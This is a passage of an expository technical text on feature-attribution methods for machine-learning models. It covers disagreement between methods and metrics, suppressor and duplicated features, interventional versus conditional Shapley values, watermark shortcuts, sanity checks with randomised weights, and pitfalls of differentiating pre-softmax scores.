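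One test used COMPAS, a data set with seven features about criminal defendants and a label for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, most of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple cases, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Among the derivative-based methods, the plain derivative agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the derivative times the feature's value agreed closely with integrated gradients, but these two groups disagreed strongly with each other.

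The two rankings can differ even in the small model, output = sigmoid(4*a* + *b* − 2). At *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 1, the derivative is 0.99 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, so *a* ranks first. Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) are 0.147 for *a* and 0.184 for *b*, so *b* ranks first. The output is more sensitive to *a*, but *b* is further from its baseline and accounts for more of the rise in output from the baseline.

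Some of the agreement scores are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. A fairly high score is therefore weak evidence that two measures agree.

Rank agreement has the opposite problem, because it can be zero for two nearly identical rankings. Suppose two methods rank 44 words in the same order, except that one moves the twelfth word to first place. The original top 11 words each move down one place, so rank agreement among the top 11 is zero, although the two top-11 lists share ten words and the rank correlation is 0.99. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was usually below 0.1, which Krishna and colleagues considered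 severe disagreement. Such shifts don't explain all of these low scores, since the rank correlations between KernelSHAP and the other methods were only 0.2 to 0.4.

With images, agreement between methods depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The derivative-based methods scored individual pixels, and every pair of them gave very different rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

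In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 other people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave were that one method had a better theory or a more recent paper, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Intuition is a poor guide to what a model does. For example, the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined did rely on the word "Posting", so the explanation that seemed wrong was useful. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts at work, half resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method.

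### Conflicts between the tests

It would be better to choose between methods by measuring how good their explanations are, but the many metrics proposed for this also conflict. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics in a 2024 benchmark called LATEC. The metrics cover faithfulness (whether the explanation follows the model's behaviour), robustness (whether it stays stable under small changes) and complexity (whether it is concise). The tests used ordinary images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, with several data sets and network designs for each.

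On ordinary images, the rank of a method could change completely with the choice of faithfulness metric:

| Method | Best rank of 17 | Worst rank of 17 | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 17 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 13 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Expected gradients | 1 | 11 | 5.9 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 9 | 17 | 14.7 | 2.9 |

The ranks that the metrics gave guided backpropagation, a variant of the derivative, varied slightly more than ranks drawn at random from 1 to 17, which would have a standard deviation of 4.9. An author who reported only one metric could call it the best method or the worst, depending on which one they chose.

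Klein and colleagues also tested whether the ranks of each method varied significantly less than random ranks. For faithfulness on images, the ranks did in 44% of the combinations of method, data set and network. The metrics may still have agreed better than chance in some of the other 56%, because a test based on only 11 ranks can miss moderate agreement.

The three complexity metrics agreed in every combination, but Klein and colleagues distrusted them because they treat every pixel separately. The metrics therefore rate a few scattered pixels as less complex than one compact region, even though the region looks simpler to a person. Since all three share this flaw, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

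Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice because it ranked consistently well for faithfulness and robustness, but it ranked last on all three complexity metrics for images. The benchmark compares methods only with one another, so a high rank doesn't show that a method is faithful enough to rely on.

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) found that different metrics seem to measure different properties of an attribution. Deletion, one of the most widely used metrics, masks the highest-scoring features first and records how quickly the model's output for the class falls. A variant starts with the lowest-scoring features, as Steppe's elimination test did, and so evaluates the other end of the ranking.

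The result of a deletion test also depends on the value that replaces a masked feature, so the test involves the same kind of choice as the methods it compares. In the small model at (0.2, 1), replacing *a* with 0 changes the output by 0.18 and replacing *b* with 0 changes it by 0.22, so a good explanation should rank *b* first. Replacing each with its average of 0.5 changes the output by 0.28 for *a* and 0.12 for *b*, so a good explanation should rank *a* first. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero therefore does better when the test uses zeros, and the derivative does better when it uses averages.

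Some researchers retrain the model after masking so that it doesn't have to make predictions for images unlike any it has seen. Gevaert and colleagues left this test out of their comparison. They argue that a retrained model can use other parts of the image, so the test measures how informative the pixels are in the data rather than how the original model used them. The same argument applies to Steppe's elimination test, which also retrained the networks. It was a reasonable way to choose inputs for a new network, but it couldn't show which measure best described the original networks.

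The two benchmarks reach different but compatible conclusions about how far their results generalise. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carried over between data sets of the same kind, but they expect this only when the data sets aren't too different. Gevaert and colleagues found that the results of metrics varied significantly across eight data sets, and they advise testing methods separately for each use. The same difficulty arises outside image recognition. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares metrics on tabular data, notes that the large choice of metrics still leaves users unclear about how to proceed.

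### Methods that agree on the wrong features

With artificial data, researchers know which features are relevant, so they don't need a metric as a proxy for the right answer. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues generated data sets of 1,000 cases in which a few features determined the class in a nonlinear way. In one data set, the cases of class 1 formed a ring in two dimensions. Another was an exclusive-or problem, and others combined these patterns. They then added irrelevant features, bringing the total number of features to as many as 2,048.

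They trained networks and applied ten attribution methods, including the plain derivative, integrated gradients and Shapley values. To get a global ranking, they averaged the absolute attributions over held-out cases. The table gives the share of the relevant features that each method placed at the top, averaged over all the numbers of irrelevant features:

| Data set | Relevant features | Ten attribution methods | Random forest's own scores |
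|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 30–34% | 100% |
| Exclusive-or | 2 | 55–58% | 55% |
| Ring and exclusive-or | 4 | 33–36% | 89% |
| Ring, exclusive-or and sum | 6 | 53–55% | 85% |

The ten methods had success rates within a few percentage points of one another on every data set, but they missed many of the relevant features. On the ring data, they did only moderately better than choosing features at random, which would have averaged about 18%. The similar success rates would therefore have given an analyst no reason to trust any of the methods.

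The methods may have performed so similarly here, despite disagreeing so much on COMPAS, because all the features in these four data sets had the same range and distribution. Multiplying a derivative by the feature's value changes the order of the features in a single case, but over many cases it tends to multiply every feature's average by about the same number. The two families of derivative-based methods then give similar global rankings.

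The attributions may have described the networks accurately despite their low scores. On the ring data, the networks predicted little better than chance once there were more than 32 features. In a separate experiment with only irrelevant features, 64 were enough for a network to fit all 1,000 cases by chance. An accurate description of such a network would have to give high scores to irrelevant features. Passemiers and colleagues therefore show that an analyst shouldn't use these attributions to find relevant features when there are few cases and many inputs, but the benchmark can't test whether the attributions were faithful to the networks.

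Agreement is even weaker evidence if developers trained the model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a parameter that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. A model trained this way may be easier to describe, which could be useful, but agreement that the training objective rewarded doesn't independently confirm that the explanations are right.

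### Mistakes or different questions

When methods disagree, some may describe the model incorrectly, or each may correctly measure something different. Krishna and colleagues lean towards the first possibility. They suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods produce "differently false explanations". In support of this, disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression.

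But the two families of derivative-based methods also disagreed for logistic regression, where mistakes are an unlikely explanation. The small model is itself a logistic regression, and its exact derivatives and integrated gradients still rank *a* and *b* in opposite orders at (0.2, 1). Krishna and colleagues also ran the sampling-based methods until the results settled, or with far more samples than usual, so random error probably accounts for little of the disagreement. A better explanation for the disagreement on tabular data is that these methods measure different things.

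In the small model, however, Mozer and Smolensky's shortcut was wrong by its own standard, because it gave only about a quarter of the rise in error it was meant to estimate. We can't tell from the infrared results how much of the shortcuts' unusual ranking came from errors like this and how much arose because they measure accuracy instead of output.

To tell whether two methods disagree because of estimation error or because they measure different things, an analyst can compare each method's results with an exact calculation of what it is supposed to estimate. This is feasible for Shapley values in a model with ten features, which have only 1,024 subsets. If a method's results differ from the exact values, its estimates are inaccurate. If both methods match their exact values and still disagree, they measure different things.

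The analyst can also use two methods to explain the same model output, with the same baseline and the same definition of an absent feature. If their rankings move closer together, differences in those choices caused at least part of the disagreement. Repeating one method with new random samples shows how much of the remaining disagreement is sampling noise.

This kind of test is most important for the pixel-level results. The plain derivative and SmoothGrad measure almost the same thing, so a strong disagreement between them suggests that the slope changes sharply with tiny changes to the image. The derivative can then be exactly right for one image and still be a poor guide to nearly identical ones. Varying the amount of noise in SmoothGrad would show how quickly the ranking changes, and therefore how far from the original image an explanation still applies.

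## Whether an important feature must carry information about the outcome

Suppose a disease raises the level of a blood marker, but healthy men have more of the marker than healthy women. The disease is equally common in both sexes, so knowing only a patient's sex doesn't help to diagnose it. A model that has both features can still do better than one that has only the marker, because it can subtract the normal level for the patient's sex. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) uses an example like this to show that some features, called suppressors, can improve predictions without being related to the outcome.

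Researchers disagree about whether a suppressor is important. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that an explanation should not present it as important. Under their criterion, the statistical association property, a feature may have a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome by itself. Others want an explanation to report whatever the model uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat the model as a system whose inputs cause its output. A feature is then important if changing its value changes the output, which makes the patient's sex important.

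### A model that subtracts a disturbance

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, reduce the problem to a single subtraction. Let y be the outcome and d a disturbance, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first feature is y + d and the second is d. The perfect model subtracts one from the other:

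output = first feature − second feature = (y + d) − d = y

The output changes by 1 for each one-unit change in either feature, so both have a derivative-based saliency of 1. Yet the second feature has no correlation with y, and a model given only this feature could do no better than always predicting the average.

If the analyst leaves out the second feature, the suppressor, and refits the model, the best prediction is half the first feature, because y accounts for half of that feature's variance. The error is then y − (y + d)/2 = (y − d)/2, which has a variance of 0.5. The error variance therefore rises from 0 to half the variance of the outcome.

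| Measure | First feature (y + d) | Second feature (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative-based saliency | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| Leave-out importance | 1 | 0.5 |
| SAGE value | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |
| Variation in the average output (Zien and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0 |

Only the last two measures give the suppressor a score of zero. The covariance is the basis of the Pattern method, which Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 as an alternative to reading a linear model's weights. The measure of Zien and colleagues groups the cases by the feature's value and calculates how much the model's average output varies between the groups. Both depend on how the features vary together in the data, so they take into account that d also appears in the first feature and cancels out.

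*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derived formulas for a more general version, in which the disturbances in the two features can have any correlation. Derivatives, permutation importance, LIME, integrated gradients and the usual kinds of Shapley value all gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the disturbances were correlated.

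They also point out that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. This would happen here if the first feature were y + 3d, because the model would have to subtract 3d. But the difference comes from the features' scales. With both features normalised to a variance of one, the weights are about 3.2 for the first feature and 3 for the suppressor. In two-feature examples of this kind, the suppressor's normalised weight is always smaller.

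### What people conclude from a score

Haufe and colleagues object to these scores because people may draw the wrong conclusions from them. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally rises with age, a model may use age to determine whether a patient's reading is unusually high. A doctor who sees a high score for age might conclude that older people are at greater risk, or might distrust a good model because the doctor knows that age is unrelated to the disease.

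Someone who uses an explanation to decide what to change can make a similar mistake. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues show that the smallest change that reverses their model's decision about a case includes a change to the suppressor. In medicine, changing a suppressor can alter the model's diagnosis without affecting the disease.

Removal tests don't resolve the disagreement, because shuffling or leaving out a suppressor makes predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that such tests give better scores to explanation methods that highlight suppressors.

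The two sides consider different changes. If the disturbance d itself rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the output stays the same. If only the recorded value of the second feature rises by 1, perhaps because a sensor is faulty, the output falls by 1. Haufe and colleagues cite the first case to question whether the model "uses" the feature at all. Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's real property from the number someone feeds into the model, and their approach concerns the number.

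Both facts can matter in the same application. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. A high score for the probe in the unaffected region would mislead a researcher looking for the source of the seizures, but a technician deciding which probes to keep needs that score. Steppe similarly aimed to choose inputs for a network, so a measure that gave suppressors a score of zero would have been harmful for that purpose.

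Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that regulators, doctors and developers need different information. Their criticism is therefore most convincing when someone presents a score as evidence about the world, but it also applies to some questions about the model. For example, a large weight on sex in a hiring model doesn't show whether the model favours one sex or is removing the effect of sex from another feature. An analyst could begin to distinguish these two cases by comparing the model's average output for men and women. Neither a weight nor a derivative gives this comparison.

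### Useful features that fail the criterion

The statistical association property is also flawed, because it would give both coordinates in the exclusive-or problem a score of zero. Neither coordinate is associated with the class by itself, but a network needs both. The two measures that correctly gave the suppressor a score of zero also give both coordinates zero.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge that looking at one feature at a time is not enough. Their example is an outcome that is the product of two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1. With these values, each flip does carry some information alone, because a 0 guarantees that the product is 0. The example works if the flips are −1 or 1, because neither flip then carries information alone. This version is a form of the exclusive-or problem.

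Gjølbye and colleagues combine the exclusive-or problem with a suppressor. The outcome is the sign of s₁ × s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are independent signals. The three features are s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d. They regard the first two as important and the third as a suppressor. But each feature by itself is independent of the outcome, so the criterion is no basis for treating them differently.

PatternLocal first fits a linear approximation to the model near one case, as LIME does. It then calculates how each feature varies with the approximation's output among nearby cases in the data. In a simulation by its developers, this brought the suppressor's score almost to zero, while LIME, Shapley values and derivatives all gave it a substantial score. But the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Among cases that are very close together, the features are almost uncorrelated, and the method returns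 roughly the linear approximation's weights, including the suppressor's.

Sometimes the data can't show which feature is the suppressor. Suppose that y is a one-bit message and d is a random one-bit key, and the sender flips the message only if the key is 1. A model that receives the sent message and the key can recover the original exactly. The key is unrelated to the original message, so it seems to be a suppressor. But these data have the same distribution as an exclusive-or problem in which two random bits jointly cause the outcome, so an analyst would have to know how the data arose to tell whether the key is a suppressor or a cause.

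The criterion is also less useful when a suppressor is slightly associated with the outcome, as Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues expect in real data. If the second feature were d + 0.1y, its correlation with y would be about 0.1. Any score would then meet the criterion, although the model would still use the feature almost entirely to remove d. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields.

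### Two identical columns

Duplicated features raise the opposite difficulty, because a feature can carry plenty of information and still have a saliency of zero. Suppose that two columns, c₁ and c₂, are identical in every case. The following models then make the same predictions:

output = 4c₁ + 0c₂

output = 2c₁ + 2c₂

The derivatives are 4 and 0 in the first model and 2 and 2 in the second. Weights of 104 and −100 would also give the same predictions, but their large derivatives would make both columns seem extremely important. In any of these models, leaving out one column and refitting doesn't reduce accuracy, because the other column supplies the same information. Leaving out both removes everything they contribute.

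The weights an analyst finds depend on how the model was trained. With ordinary backpropagation, identical columns that feed the same node get identical weight updates, so the difference between their weights never changes. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1 and have to add up to 4, they end at 2.2 and 1.8. Small starting weights therefore lead to a nearly even split, and averaging over many networks makes the scores even closer.

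Splitting importance evenly between two copies of a feature can rank both below a feature that matters less than the pair, as d does in the earlier model c₁ + c₂ + 1.5d. An analyst therefore has to score the copies as a group.

The different derivatives describe a real difference between the models. If the sensor for c₂ fails and reads 0, the first model's predictions stay the same, but the second model's are halved. The original data can't show this difference because the two columns are equal in every case.

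### Breaking correlations or keeping them

Shapley values involve the same choice between describing the model and describing the data. Interventional values break the correlations between present and absent features, while conditional values keep them.

In this example, the two identical columns have an average of 0, and both are 1 in the case being explained. For the model 4c₁, the interventional values are 4 for c₁ and 0 for c₂, because changing c₂ alone has no effect. The conditional values are 2 for each column, because knowing either column reveals the other. Whichever comes first receives the full 4, and each comes first in half of the orders. For the model 2c₁ + 2c₂, both methods give each column 2.

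The conditional values are therefore the same for any two models that make the same predictions on the data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes the axiom behind the equal split, which requires equal attributions for features that are identically informative about the model's prediction.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) named the two goals in the title of their paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They argue that neither kind of Shapley value is right for every purpose, and they tested each on a task that suited it.

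For the first task, they trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. This result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value is

weight × (the applicant's value − the average value)

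which is exactly how much the model's sum changes when that feature moves to the average. The experiment does confirm that conditional values can direct an applicant to features that have little effect on the model's decision.

For the second task, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional Shapley values identified more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they also assigned importance to genes that the model did not use. But interventional values did about as well when the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads the weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six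 hours. Someone searching for relevant genes may therefore find it easier to change the model than to use conditional Shapley values.

Critics object that conditional values can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Janzing and colleagues show this with two identical features, each either 0 or 1, and a model that returns the first. When both are 1, the second feature gets a conditional value of 0.25, half of the output's distance from its average. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) varies the example so that the two features agree only with probability p. When both are 1, the second feature's conditional value is then p/2 − 0.25, which is 0.15 at p = 0.8 and zero at p = 0.5, where the features are independent. Its interventional value is zero for every p.

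Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a feature it is supposed to ignore.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. If none of a case's values occur anywhere else in the data, the case matches only itself. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi reduced the problem by also counting nearby values as matches, but the scores changed depending on how close a value had to be to count.

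Chen and colleagues suggest that giving credit to unused features could be useful. They predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received a conditional score because it is correlated with features that were. Similarly, a conditional score for a protected attribute could show that a model depends on it indirectly, although they note that a simple correlation analysis could also find features that stand in for the attribute. In a fairness check, an interventional score of zero shows only that the model doesn't use the attribute itself, so the model's decisions may still be related to it.

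Keeping correlations doesn't solve the suppressor problem, however. In the model that subtracts d, take a case where y = 1 and d = 2, so the features are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. With averages of zero, the interventional Shapley values are 3 and −2. The conditional values are 1.25 and −0.25, so the suppressor's score is much smaller but still not zero. The table compares three kinds of feature that the measures treat differently:

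| Measure | Suppressor | Unused duplicate | Coordinate in the exclusive-or problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | Nonzero | Zero | Nonzero |
| Leaving out and refitting | Nonzero | Zero | Nonzero |
| Interventional Shapley value | Nonzero | Zero | Nonzero |
| Conditional Shapley value | Nonzero | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| Covariance with the output | Zero | Nonzero | Zero |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends interventional values for debugging a model and conditional values for measuring how well features predict the outcome in the observed data. This is reasonable advice, but a conditional value can be "true to the data" without reflecting the feature's own relationship with the outcome.

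### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe show how a conditional Shapley value can mislead even when the analyst knows the exact distribution of the data. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates eaten + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise

Breakfast has no effect on whether the patient has diabetes. But suppose the test shows a glucose level of 130. With the chosen noise level and 15% of patients having diabetes, the probability of diabetes is about 97% if the patient ate 30 units of carbohydrates and 21% if the patient ate 60, because a large breakfast explains the high reading. High carbohydrate intake therefore gets a negative Shapley value, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

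Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, changes how the other features enter the calculation. When it scores carbohydrates, it treats glucose as if someone had set its level, not as a measurement that diabetes and breakfast had produced. A level set this way contains no evidence about diabetes, so correcting it for breakfast adds no information and carbohydrates score zero. When the method scores glucose, it still corrects for breakfast, and it credits the correction to glucose.

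The method can also correct the sign of the score for a feature that does matter. In a second simulated example, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but ordinary Shapley values made it appear to lower the risk, again because it helps to explain a high glucose reading. cc-Shapley gave it a score with the expected sign.

To use cc-Shapley, an analyst has to know which variables cause which. This knowledge would distinguish the key from a cause in the coded message, and the method would score the two cases differently. In most applications, nobody has a complete causal diagram. The method also requires a separate model for every subset of features, so it quickly becomes impractical as features are added. It estimates the outcome directly from the data, so it describes how the features relate to the outcome, not what a particular hospital's model does.

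### Watermarks on cats and dogs

These examples are mostly small and artificial, so they don't show how much attributions in practice depend on whether a feature is informative. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images, following up a well-known finding from 2019. Researchers had applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier that recognised horses, and LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mainly on the horse pictures. Many people took this as proof that attributions can expose such shortcuts.

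Clark and colleagues collected 4,800 images of cats and 4,800 of dogs and trained convolutional networks in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was informative. In the second, half of the images of each animal had it, so it was uninformative. In the third, no training image had it.

The networks in the first setting learned the shortcut. The researchers measured accuracy by the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. This probability was 0.92 on new images with the same pattern of watermarks, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. Networks from the second setting scored 0.89 on both sets of images.

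The researchers then gave every network the same test images with and without the watermark, and applied five attribution methods. For each image, they divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermark's area by the average importance of a pixel in the whole image. This ratio was typically about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, whichever way the network had been trained. The table shows how much of the variance in the ratio each factor explained:

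| Method | Watermark present or absent | Informative or uninformative in training | All three training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP, epsilon version | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP, alpha-beta version | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The presence of the watermark therefore explained at least 45% of the variance, and whether it had been informative explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve a network, also highlighted the watermark. So an analyst who sees a highlighted watermark learns very little about whether the network relies on it as a shortcut. The 2019 result was correct about that classifier, but the same kind of map could have appeared even if the classifier had learned nothing from the watermark.

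In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues made images of animals darker and images of vehicles lighter. The share of importance given to lightness depended mainly on how light the test image was, and hardly at all on whether lightness had been informative in training. Deconvolution was the exception, since it gave lightness more importance in altered images only when the network had learned to use lightness.

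Clark and colleagues' results don't fully support their suggestion that attributions are "largely independent of the actual model". The three training settings together explained between 8% and 31% of the variance, mostly because the watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks. The watermark did affect these networks, whose accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had one. A high score may therefore have correctly shown that an unfamiliar object was disrupting the network, even though the network hadn't learned a shortcut.

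The study also used the absolute values of the attributions, which discarded their signs. In a network that has learned the shortcut, the watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in nearly every image, while in a network from the second setting there is no reason for it to favour either animal. Signed attributions might therefore have distinguished the two networks.

Some of the effect comes from how the images were coded. When the researchers reversed the coding so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, the networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP, the watermark lowered the importance of its area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients for networks that had seen watermarks in training. These methods depend on how far each pixel is from zero, and a bright watermark is far from zero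 only under the original coding. A different baseline might therefore have changed the results considerably. The study used the methods' default settings and one network design, and it did not test the plain derivative or LIME.

The results may not apply to tabular data. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so a filter that has learned to respond to the edge of an ear will also respond to the edge of a letter in a watermark. A network trained on a table has separate weights for each column, and training can shrink the weights of a useless column without affecting the others. In Steppe's exclusive-or networks, the informative columns scored far higher than the noise columns, but those networks were small and had few irrelevant features.

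An unusual value in a table can still stand out as a watermark does in an image. In a linear model, a feature's interventional Shapley value grows in magnitude as the feature's value moves away from its average, so an extreme value in a nearly irrelevant column can receive a larger attribution than an ordinary value in a useful one. Researchers could measure how much this matters by training the same model on three versions of a table, in which one column is informative, shuffled or constant, and comparing that column's attributions for identical test cases. The watermark study did this for images.

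## Whether scores predict how a model responds to changed inputs

A saliency map that highlights a watermark is most useful if an analyst can use it to predict what the model would do without the watermark. Researchers can test such predictions by changing the input and running the model again, without first agreeing on what "importance" means.

Multiplying the derivative by the change in a feature gives the predicted change in the output. In the small model, where output = sigmoid(4a + b − 2), the derivative with respect to *a* at (0, 1) is 0.786, so raising *a* by 0.1 should raise the output by 0.079. It actually raises it by 0.085. Predictions for larger changes can be far less accurate. At (1, 1), the derivative is 0.181, so lowering *a* to 0 should lower the output by 0.181, but the output actually falls by 0.684.

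The error is at most half the largest second derivative between the original and changed inputs, times the square of the change. In the small model, the second derivative with respect to *a* never exceeds 1.54, so a change of 0.1 gives an error of at most 0.008. For a change of 1, the limit is 0.77, which is almost no help when the output is between 0 and 1.

For most networks, the analyst can compute the derivative but doesn't know the limit on the second derivative, and so can't tell how small a change must be for the derivative to predict its effect accurately. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) illustrates the problem by adding a low, rapid wave to a function. Adding 0.001 × sin(1000a) to the small model's output changes it by at most 0.001. But at *a* = 0 it raises the derivative from 0.786 to 1.786, so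 the predicted effect of raising *a* by 0.1 is about twice the real one. The new derivative is accurate only for changes much smaller than 0.001.

### Scores that ignore the trained weights

Replacing a network's weights with random numbers completely changes its responses, so a saliency score that stays the same can't have predicted those responses. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of trained image classifiers one layer or block at a time, from the output down to the input, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals at each stage.

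Three of the methods modify the derivative. Guided backpropagation passes derivatives back through the network but discards the negative ones at every ReLU node. GradCAM uses the derivatives at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map of regions. Guided GradCAM multiplies the maps from the other two methods.

| Method | Map after randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Derivative | Changed |
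| GradCAM | Changed |
| Integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
| Derivative × pixel value | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Did not change |
| Guided GradCAM | Did not change |

Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM are therefore unsuitable for predicting what a particular network will do. Yet guided backpropagation ranked first among 17 methods on at least one faithfulness metric in the LATEC benchmark, so a method can do well on such a metric and still be unsuitable for this purpose.

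The results for integrated gradients depend on how the analyst reads the map. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black, and with a black baseline the black pixels always score zero, so even a random network gives a map in the shape of the digit. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by the absolute value of their scores, the rankings before and after randomising the network's weights were similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The attributions depended on the weights, but a person looking at the map could easily have missed this.

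In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. The derivative and GradCAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape. Someone who saw only the last two kinds of map might have thought the networks had learned to recognise digits.

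Some of the maps also closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image. Adebayo and colleagues explain why using a network with a single convolutional layer. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLU nodes are active. In an evenly coloured region, the pattern of active nodes is the same everywhere, so the derivative is too. At an edge, the pattern and the derivative change, so the edge appears on the map even if the filter's weights are random.

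Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. If a method scored each feature by one arbitrarily chosen weight, its scores would change whenever those weights did, but they would still be useless for predicting the output.

### Scores taken before the softmax

The derivative passes both tests, but it can still mislead if the analyst differentiates the wrong quantity. Simonyan and colleagues, like many later researchers, used a class's score before the softmax layer. The softmax turns the scores S₁, S₂, … into probabilities:

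probability of class k = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function g(x) to every class score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the derivative of each class score changes by the derivative of g, which can be anything.

The small model shows how serious this is. Written as a softmax classifier with two classes, it has the scores 4a + b − 2 and 0. Now add 5b − 4a to both:

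| Version | Score of class 1 | Score of class 2 | Probability of class 1 | Derivatives of class 1's score (*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4a + b − 2 | 0 | sigmoid(4a + b − 2) | 4, 1 |
| Altered | 6b − 2 | 5b − 4a | sigmoid(4a + b − 2) | 0, 6 |

An analyst who examined class 1's score in the altered version would conclude that *a* has no effect, although changing *a* from 0 to 1 can raise the probability by more than 0.7. Integrated gradients and Shapley values of the same score would also wrongly show no effect.

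Someone could deliberately alter a model to distort some of its saliency heatmaps without changing the probabilities it outputs. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an altered version of VGG19, an image classifier, that gives the same probabilities as the original. Heatmaps made from its pre-softmax scores were strongly distorted, while those made from the probabilities did not change.

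Derivatives of the final outputs avoid the problem, because two networks with the same outputs for every input must have the same derivatives. Steppe and Bauer differentiated the final outputs. Their networks also had a separate sigmoid for each output instead of a softmax, so adding a function to the sums would have changed the outputs. However, final outputs saturate, so their derivatives shrink toward zero as the outputs approach 0 or 1. With a softmax, an analyst can avoid both problems by differentiating the difference between two classes' scores, because the added function cancels in the subtraction and the difference doesn't flatten out as the probabilities approach 0 or 1. In both versions of the small model, the difference is 4a + b − 2, and its derivatives with respect to a and b are 4 and 1.

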